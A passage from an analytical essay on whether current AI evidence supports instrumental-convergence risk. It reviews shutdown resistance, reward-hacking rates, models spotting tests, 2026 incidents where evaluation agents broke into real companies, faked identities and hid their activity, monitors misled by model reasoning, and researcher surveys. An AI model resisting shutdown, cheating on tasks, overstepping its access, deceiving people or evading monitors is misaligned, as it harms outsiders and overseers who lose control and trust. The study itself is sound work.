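The critic describes the theory correctly. Bostrom argued that whatever goal an agent has gives it a reason to preserve itself, and a model that interferes with a shutdown to finish some math problems is a small example. The difficulty of listing every harmful means also arises in the case of the river and the groundwater. When asked, a defender of the DeepMind reading conceded that a general order to obey the user's intent wouldn't have ended the resistance. He explained that the situation was so odd that the model couldn't tell what the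 user intended.

But the results do count against the stronger claim that an agent with a goal will resist shutdown whatever people tell it. A classic paperclip maximizer would ignore a request to stop. These models mostly put the request ahead of their task, so they were weighing more than the task alone. The test can't show how they would behave if the goal came from training rather than from a prompt. One of the DeepMind researchers expected stronger resistance in that case.

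Thorstad doubts that these results support predictions of catastrophe. He points out that the models faced a single task, in which carrying on would have done no harm, and he thinks most of the remaining problem lay with Grok 4. His first point is right, but the second depends on whether the models were told to comply. After a simple instruction to do so, Grok 4 was the only one of the three most capable models that still resisted often, though the smaller o4-mini also resisted in 15 to 23 percent of runs. Without the instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted in the great majority of runs, and this is the rate to expect when someone forgets the instruction or doesn't realize it is needed.

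### Making money and keeping a balance

Two other benchmarks from 2025 tested the theory more directly. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* gave language models goals such as making money and looked for the instrumental goals that Bostrom and Omohundro had predicted. It hypothesized that reinforcement learning on results would encourage these goals more than training on human feedback does. In early experiments, a model told to make money sometimes tried to copy itself. The theory predicts this, but machines that copy themselves to gain power are also common in the text that models learn from, so a model could reproduce the idea without working out that copying would help.

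The BioBlue tests are harder to explain in that way, because the tasks were dull. Models had to keep a quantity near a target over many steps, as the body does with its temperature, or balance several needs at once. Too much was as bad as too little. Models often did this well for a while, then began to increase the quantity without limit, or focused on one need and neglected the others. They usually didn't recover after that.

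This is some evidence against Drexler's argument about bounded tasks. The models had a bounded goal and understood it well enough to pursue it successfully at first, yet they ended up acting as if it were unbounded. But a model in a long run sees a record of its own earlier actions, and it may simply continue a pattern. If it raised the quantity in the last five steps, it may raise it again because that is the most predictable next step. A model stuck in a loop like this isn't seeking a maximum and probably wouldn't overcome obstacles to reach one, though it could still do damage if it controlled something important.

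### How often agents cheat

Most of the recent evidence is about cheating, where a model reaches its goal by breaking the rules of the task. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the rates from the final version of Palisade's paper. The reasoning model o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36 percent of 123 runs.

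*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess test and several others, and found that small changes to the prompt could change the results. The post calls tests of this kind noisy and easy to game. But o3 cheated by far the most across the scenarios and often did so when told not to, which is hard to attribute to ambiguous instructions. The post suggests that a lot of training on automatically graded tasks might lead a model to act as if every prompt told it to win at all costs.

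By 2026 researchers had moved from games to ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. At least one model never took a shortcut. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own security tests, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It hadn't prompted any model to cheat, and it treated its figures as minimums because its automated monitor could miss cases. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. GPT-4o's good answer about tumors is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a task.

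MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. That figure depends heavily on the tasks, so it can't be compared with rates from other tests.

A tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 makes comparisons easier, because it puts 20 models through the same scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists most of the results:

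| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

One recorded case closely resembles the river example on a smaller scale. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Its goal was defined only in terms of free space, with no provision for the other team's work.

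The most important result in the table is how much the cheating rates vary between models. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and it cheated least, so cheating doesn't simply rise with ability. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over this behavior, which is encouraging, but some have used it much less than others.

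Small differences mean less because each variant of a scenario ran only five times. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 goes from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even if an agent cheats in only 0.8 percent of tasks, independently each time, a company that gives it 100 such tasks a day should expect at least one cheat on about 55 percent of days. That figure would be lower if the agent has fewer temptations to cheat in everyday work than in the test.

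Agents can also cheat more often when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which is harder to excuse than copying an accepted one, since acceptance could reasonably be taken as a sign of what the people in charge wanted. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no examples to copy, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't.

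Cheating on a test is much less serious than harming people, but Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 that connects the two. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that is typical, a high cheating rate is a warning sign even when each cheat is trivial. The tracker doesn't measure whether cheating leads to more serious misbehavior.

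### When the model suspects a test

All of these results come from constructed scenarios, and models sometimes notice this. The DeepMind researchers found that Gemini often treated the shutdown scenario as a puzzle in which getting past the notice might be the real challenge. One reader found the resistance strange, since a person told to let someone take their pen during a quiz wouldn't normally hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison, because a player who finds a key and hears a voice warn that taking it will end the game may well assume that the warning is part of the game. MIRI's report describes a more deliberate case from March 2026, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers.

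A model that suspects it is being tested can do more harm than it would in a real situation, or less. For example, a model might do harm in 5 percent of real situations of a certain kind and recognize a staged version 60 percent of the time. If it treats the tests it recognizes as games and does harm in 90 percent of them, the measured rate will be 56 percent. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, the measured rate will be 2 percent. Experimenters couldn't tell from the score alone whether it was too high or too low. Both the low figures in Gray Swan's table and the high ones in the chess and shutdown tests are subject to this problem. Keeping the scenarios private stops a model from memorizing them, but it can still recognize the type of scenario.

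Even if the model blackmailed someone because the scenario read like a thriller, the result still matters if the model would do the same with real emails. A company's actual inbox can contain evidence of an affair and a plan to replace some software, and the model's reason for making a threat wouldn't matter to the people involved. The reason does help predict when a model will cause harm. A model that reasons about means and ends should do harm wherever it is useful, including in dull situations where a model that follows stories should be harmless.

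Mundane scenarios are therefore a better test of the classic prediction. The deleted file is stronger evidence than it may seem, because few stories are about shared storage and the model is less likely to be imitating one. But the harm in such tests is small. As experimenters raise the stakes, the scenario looks more like fiction and the model has more reason to suspect a test, so staged experiments are least reliable for the severe harms that concern the classic problem. The unplanned breaches of 2026, in which models on assigned tasks got into real companies' systems, are of interest partly because nobody had staged the harm.

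## What happened when models pursued narrow tasks in the real world

The best-documented breaches of 2026 began as hacking exercises. Testers use capture-the-flag tasks to measure how well a model can attack computers. The model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. In several of these tests, models attacked real companies and people because that looked like a way to finish the task.

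### From practice targets to real ones

OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case on July 21. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to get the solutions to the benchmark the model was taking, which makes it a means to the narrow goal of a test score.

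OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. That search missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by a Claude model, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

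The prompts in all four cases stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. In each run, one agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run failing to get the flag from a fictional company, then found a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded user data from the real company and deleted a user's account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the test.

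Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's public software repository, expecting its practice target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In the third case, an internal research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

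In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, yet it also broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. A classic maximizer would not try to quit while any chance of success remained, so this case fits the theory least well.

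### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

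In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic had found no concealment or coordination in its own four cases.

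Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, so AISI concluded that it deceived them because this helped with the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. But the models' own training, which is separate from those filters, was still in place. The test showed that AISI was wrong to think this training made it unnecessary to tell the models not to deceive people.

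### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been looking for a flag in what they took to be a simulation, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment called the models' behavior misaligned and reckless. It said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

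One experiment behind this change tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize that output from the incident came from real systems. Researchers showed each piece of output by itself to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent. It could recognize the signs, but during the task it nearly always explained them away or ignored them.

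The researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without these signs.

Anthropic had noted in the July account that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself when it realized its target was real. That may have been luck, because when researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

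Explicit limits restrained the models more effectively than evidence that the target was a real company. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69 percent of reruns, and proof that the business had existed for years hardly changed this. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

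The July account was right that the setup contributed. Anthropic had given the models false information, and realistic targets are normal in these exercises. In both accounts, the models had no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic changed its mind about how the models handled evidence that they were hurting someone.

Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One version had been rewarded in training for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other because employees found it much more usable. This resembles Carlsmith's worry that the less safe system may be the more attractive one to deploy. More training on accepting impossible tasks may be a partial remedy, since a version that received it showed less biased reasoning in later tests.

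### Telling the model that its target is real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and simulated everything the model did next.

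After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every rerun, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 reruns. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

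An agent that gave outsiders no weight would behave much like this, because learning that a victim is real would not change its choice. The effect of the prohibition is harder to reconcile with the classic picture, in which an agent ignores any instruction that isn't part of its goal. Mythos 5 gave considerable weight to a clear order but apparently very little to the harm itself.

Anthropic got a different result in one of its own experiments. Telling Mythos 5 in a single line that the system was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading its package there, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line immediately before the model's next action, while AISI's edits were part of a long summary.

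Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

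AISI and Anthropic also built new simulated exercises to see how common the behavior is. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
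| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of these four models in both tests, but the results differ on how safe the newer models are. Mythos 5.1 looks nearly harmless in one test and does serious harm in a third of runs in the other. Part of the gap comes from Anthropic's broader definition, and part may come from its automated tester, which tries to provoke bad behavior.

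AISI also tested three other recent OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, much as the weaker paperclip maker leaves the river alone only because the neighbors could stop it. Its clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

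The newer Anthropic models usually said that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. But they also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is genuine. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may overstate how often it would attack a real target.

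### How closely the incidents match the classic problem

| Feature of the classic problem | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| A narrow goal | Present: find the flag or solve the benchmark |
| Harm to outsiders as a side effect | Present: companies, their users and a volunteer programmer |
| Means that nobody asked for | Present: accounts, credentials, money and false identities |
| Superintelligence | Absent: Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques |
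| A lasting goal | No sign of one: the goal came from the prompt |
| A bid for general power | Absent |

Mythos 5's search for resources is a small example of instrumental convergence. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, which cost money, so it tried to get money, including cryptocurrency. Once it found a free email service, it no longer needed money and went back to the package. As in Sharadin's stick of gum example, it sought only as much as the task required. The incident supports the claim that narrow tasks lead to requests for money and access, but not the claim that agents will want them without limit.

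The models' rationalizing differs from the classic story, in which a paperclip maximizer wouldn't need to persuade itself that a river was fake before poisoning it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, no model did severe harm while stating that both the computers and the people were real. This suggests that training had taught the models some objection to causing harm, but that they could reason their way around it.

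Such a weak objection may still be worth strengthening, and the lower rates in newer models suggest that developers can strengthen it. But a model's false reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Drexler's independent monitors would have to judge an agent by its actions as well as its explanation.

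### Mathematical goals that did no reported damage

Some of the strongest AI systems of 2026 pursued narrow goals without any reported harm to outsiders. In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The dispute that followed was about which mathematicians deserved credit. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes dozens of agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Minsky's imaginary program took over the Earth to solve.

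These results count against the crudest form of the classic prediction, that any very capable system with a narrow goal will grab whatever resources it can. They are a weak test of the more careful form, that an agent will take resources only when this improves its chances enough to justify the risk. Agents that already expect to find a proof have little to gain by stealing computing power, and they could lose the run if somebody noticed.

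Suppose instead that the agents have only a 1 percent chance of finding a proof with their own computers. Stealing more computers would raise this to 30 percent if the run continued, but there is a 10 percent risk that somebody would notice and end it. Stealing therefore gives them a 0.9 × 30 percent, or 27 percent, chance of success, so a pure maximizer would steal. This means a run tests the prediction only if the permitted route seems very unlikely to work and a harmful one is available. If the mathematical agents could access only their own computers and a proof checker, they had no opportunity to harm anyone. A proof also ends the task, so a successful run doesn't show what the agents would do with a goal that can never be completed.

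The objective matters too. A computer can check a proof exactly, so there is little gap between the score and what mathematicians want. The gap was much larger in the hacking tests, because the flag counted as success however the model got it. In three of Anthropic's four cases, the model turned to real targets only after it had lost its practice target or failed to get the flag from it. In the fourth, Mythos 5 chose its plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions, long before it had run out of other things to try.

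### What a handful of incidents can measure

Nobody knows how often models do this when they get the chance. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The second rate is almost 5,000 times the first, mainly because the two rates cover different kinds of runs. AISI gave every run internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained access, whether or not it did. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which a model had a harmful option, could tell that it was harmful and had something to gain from it.

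The known incidents were also found only where somebody looked. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions, and one of Anthropic's cases went undiscovered for about seven months. The lack of reported damage from the mathematics runs is therefore weaker evidence that they did no harm than a search of their records would be.

Hacking tests probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary work, because they instruct a model to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in normal use. But in Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. There is also at least one case from outside a laboratory. Anthropic's review of its summer research describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack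 on a software project's maintainer to make him change his mind after its contribution was rejected.

Most of this evidence comes from organizations reporting on their own models or tests. Companies that don't look for incidents have none to disclose, so the record may make more open developers look worse. Anthropic's first account was more favorable than its later one. Its willingness to correct the first account makes the later one more credible, but the later one still relies heavily on AI models to classify what other AI models did. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its incident so that outsiders can check its interpretation. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, is due to review both Anthropic's and AISI's cases, with access to transcripts that the public can't see.

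## Surveys of AI researchers

The newest large survey of AI risk experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), collected responses from 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. One of the 24 risks it covered was that AI would pursue its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. On average, the experts gave this about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 9 percent chance with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

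These estimates cover more than the classic problem, because a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A trading agent that crashed a market might qualify without taking over anything. The estimates depend heavily on the definition. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030.

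A minority of high estimates can also raise an average. If eight experts in ten said 1 percent and the other two said 41 percent, the average would be 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, and list misalignment among the risks with more disagreement. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20 percent completed the survey.

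Expert panels that don't give numerical estimates report the same disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an earlier international report, which found that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible and others consider it likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still unclear whether current research on misalignment will be enough. But it uses "misalignment" broadly enough to include a chatbot that threatened a user, which has little to do with a superintelligence pursuing a narrow goal.

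### Russell's argument in three surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has worked with collaborators to survey people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. These surveys asked about something much closer to the classic problem. The results are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which covers a 2016 survey, and in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

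Respondents read a shortened version of the argument in Russell's 2014 essay, *Of myths and moonshine*. It began by locating the concern in a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not in "spooky emergent consciousness", and then gave two premises:

1. The machine's utility function may not perfectly match human values, which are very difficult to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it succeed in its assigned task.

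The passage then gave Russell's point that a system optimizing *n* variables for an objective that depends on only *k* of them "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later turned this point into a theorem. The passage compared the problem to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

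AI Impacts asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem today, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
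| Not important, or not a real problem | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| More valuable to work on than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Less valuable to work on than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

Only some respondents saw these questions, and in 2023 about 1,300 people answered each one. The published 2016 results label the second-highest answer "an important problem" rather than "a very important problem", so the first comparison may not be exact.

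Most of the change in researchers' views came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2022 survey closed that August, and its respondents already took the problem much more seriously than those in 2016 had. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who put it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21 to 13 percent. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but AI Impacts found that respondents from the original two had views similar to everyone else's.

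All these answers predate the agents and incidents of 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

### Important, hard and not a priority

In 2023, most respondents said the problem was at least very important and harder than other problems, but fewer than a third thought it was more valuable to work on. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it crazy not to place it among the most important problems in the field. A commenter replied with the maxim that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. On that view, a researcher could accept Russell's argument and still work on something else, because nobody knows how to make progress on the problem.

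The timing of changes in researchers' views doesn't fit another possible explanation, that they thought the danger was far off. If that were the reason, they should have valued Russell's problem more as they came to expect advanced AI sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who called it more valuable than other problems more than tripled, while their combined forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, but the share rose by only four points.

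Researchers also seem to believe some parts of the argument more than others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the full paper on the 2023 survey, reports how likely about 650 people thought it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Of these respondents, 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance.

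The part of Russell's argument about unexpected solutions had wide support, but his second premise, or at least the power-seeking that Bostrom and Carlsmith derive from it, had much less. The question about his argument can't show this difference because it combines the two. Someone who accepts that objectives leave things out, but doubts that machines will seek resources, could reasonably answer that the argument points at an important problem.

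### Who knows the term "instrumental convergence"

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several concepts from AI safety and machine learning. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program in Cambridge.

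Only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term, but this understates the share, since it leaves out people who knew the term a little or had only heard of it. By comparison, 47 percent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

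Researchers can accept the idea without knowing the term. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Specialists also often don't know one another's vocabulary. For example, 43 percent had never heard of, or had only heard of, empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. Field also reports that 29 percent of those familiar with the term thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The familiar group had only about 23 people, so the gap would have disappeared if three of them had answered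 differently.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites the survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their exposure to safety ideas. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't establish that, because people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek out the arguments.

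A third possibility is that the link comes from the mix of people in the sample. Suppose 10 safety researchers all know the term and are all worried. Among 100 other experts, 14 know the term, and half are worried both among those who know it and among those who don't. Then 17 of the 24 people who know the term are worried, or 71 percent, compared with 50 percent of those who don't. Familiarity would seem to increase worry even though it had no effect on anyone.

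Field's survey included an experiment that could separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, including an excerpt from the same essay by Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the readings had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

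In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 percent to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while those who had thought little about them gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues caution that thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are worried. Their paper also reports a much larger gap, with 71 percent of the first group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent median it reports for the same outcome among people who had thought more.

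### How wording changes the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, which is closer to the classic problem. The median was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent. The second question's answers should be no higher than the first's, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

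The same pattern appeared in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version of the question. AI Impacts suggested then that it might be noise, or that people find a specific story more likely than a general one. In 2023 the two versions received 661 and 1,321 answers, and chance alone would produce such a large gap between the averages less than 1 percent of the time. The second explanation looks better, which is a reason to distrust probabilities that people give just after reading about a genie or King Midas.

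The way the questions about Russell's argument were presented could have raised agreement. Respondents read an argument that the problem is real, attributed to a well-known computer scientist, without any counterarguments. Three of the five possible answers to the question about importance began with "Yes". The surveys can't show how much this affected the answers, because everyone who got the question saw the same passage. Since the wording stayed nearly the same from year to year, the change over time is probably more reliable than the level of agreement in any one year.

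### The people who didn't answer

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, so its results could in principle differ greatly from the views of everyone invited. Among respondents, 54 percent thought Russell's problem was at least very important. Among everyone invited, the share would be about 8 percent if none of the nonrespondents thought so, and 93 percent if all of them did.

AI Impacts described its survey in the invitation only as being about the future of AI progress, and it paid participants $50, so it wasn't relying on their interest in risk. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the later questions. Respondents who had barely thought about the impacts of advanced AI gave the same median probability of extinction as the whole group, 5 percent, so people already worried about AI don't explain that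 figure. AI Impacts doesn't report the same check for responses to Russell's argument, where it would be just as useful.

### What agreement is worth

The surveys refute the claim that people who build AI dismiss the classic problem. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance. AI Impacts, which organizes the surveys, treats the argument's soundness as a separate question. Its *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* calls a broader version of the case "suggestive but not watertight". One of its objections is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, yet they haven't destroyed humanity. Another is that valuable AI systems might be like horses, which have goals and are useful without zealously pursuing anything. A respondent could call the problem very important without having an answer to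 either objection.

AI researchers know more about some steps of the argument than others. People who train neural networks are well placed to judge whether training produces unintended goals, but they have less expertise in how governments would respond to a dangerous system or how hard it would be for one to take power.

Even AI researchers' forecasts about AI can be far off. In 2023, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. Many researchers had judged Russell's argument while expecting AI this capable to be decades away. Their error doesn't show that they also underestimate the risk, because a capable system can be safe.
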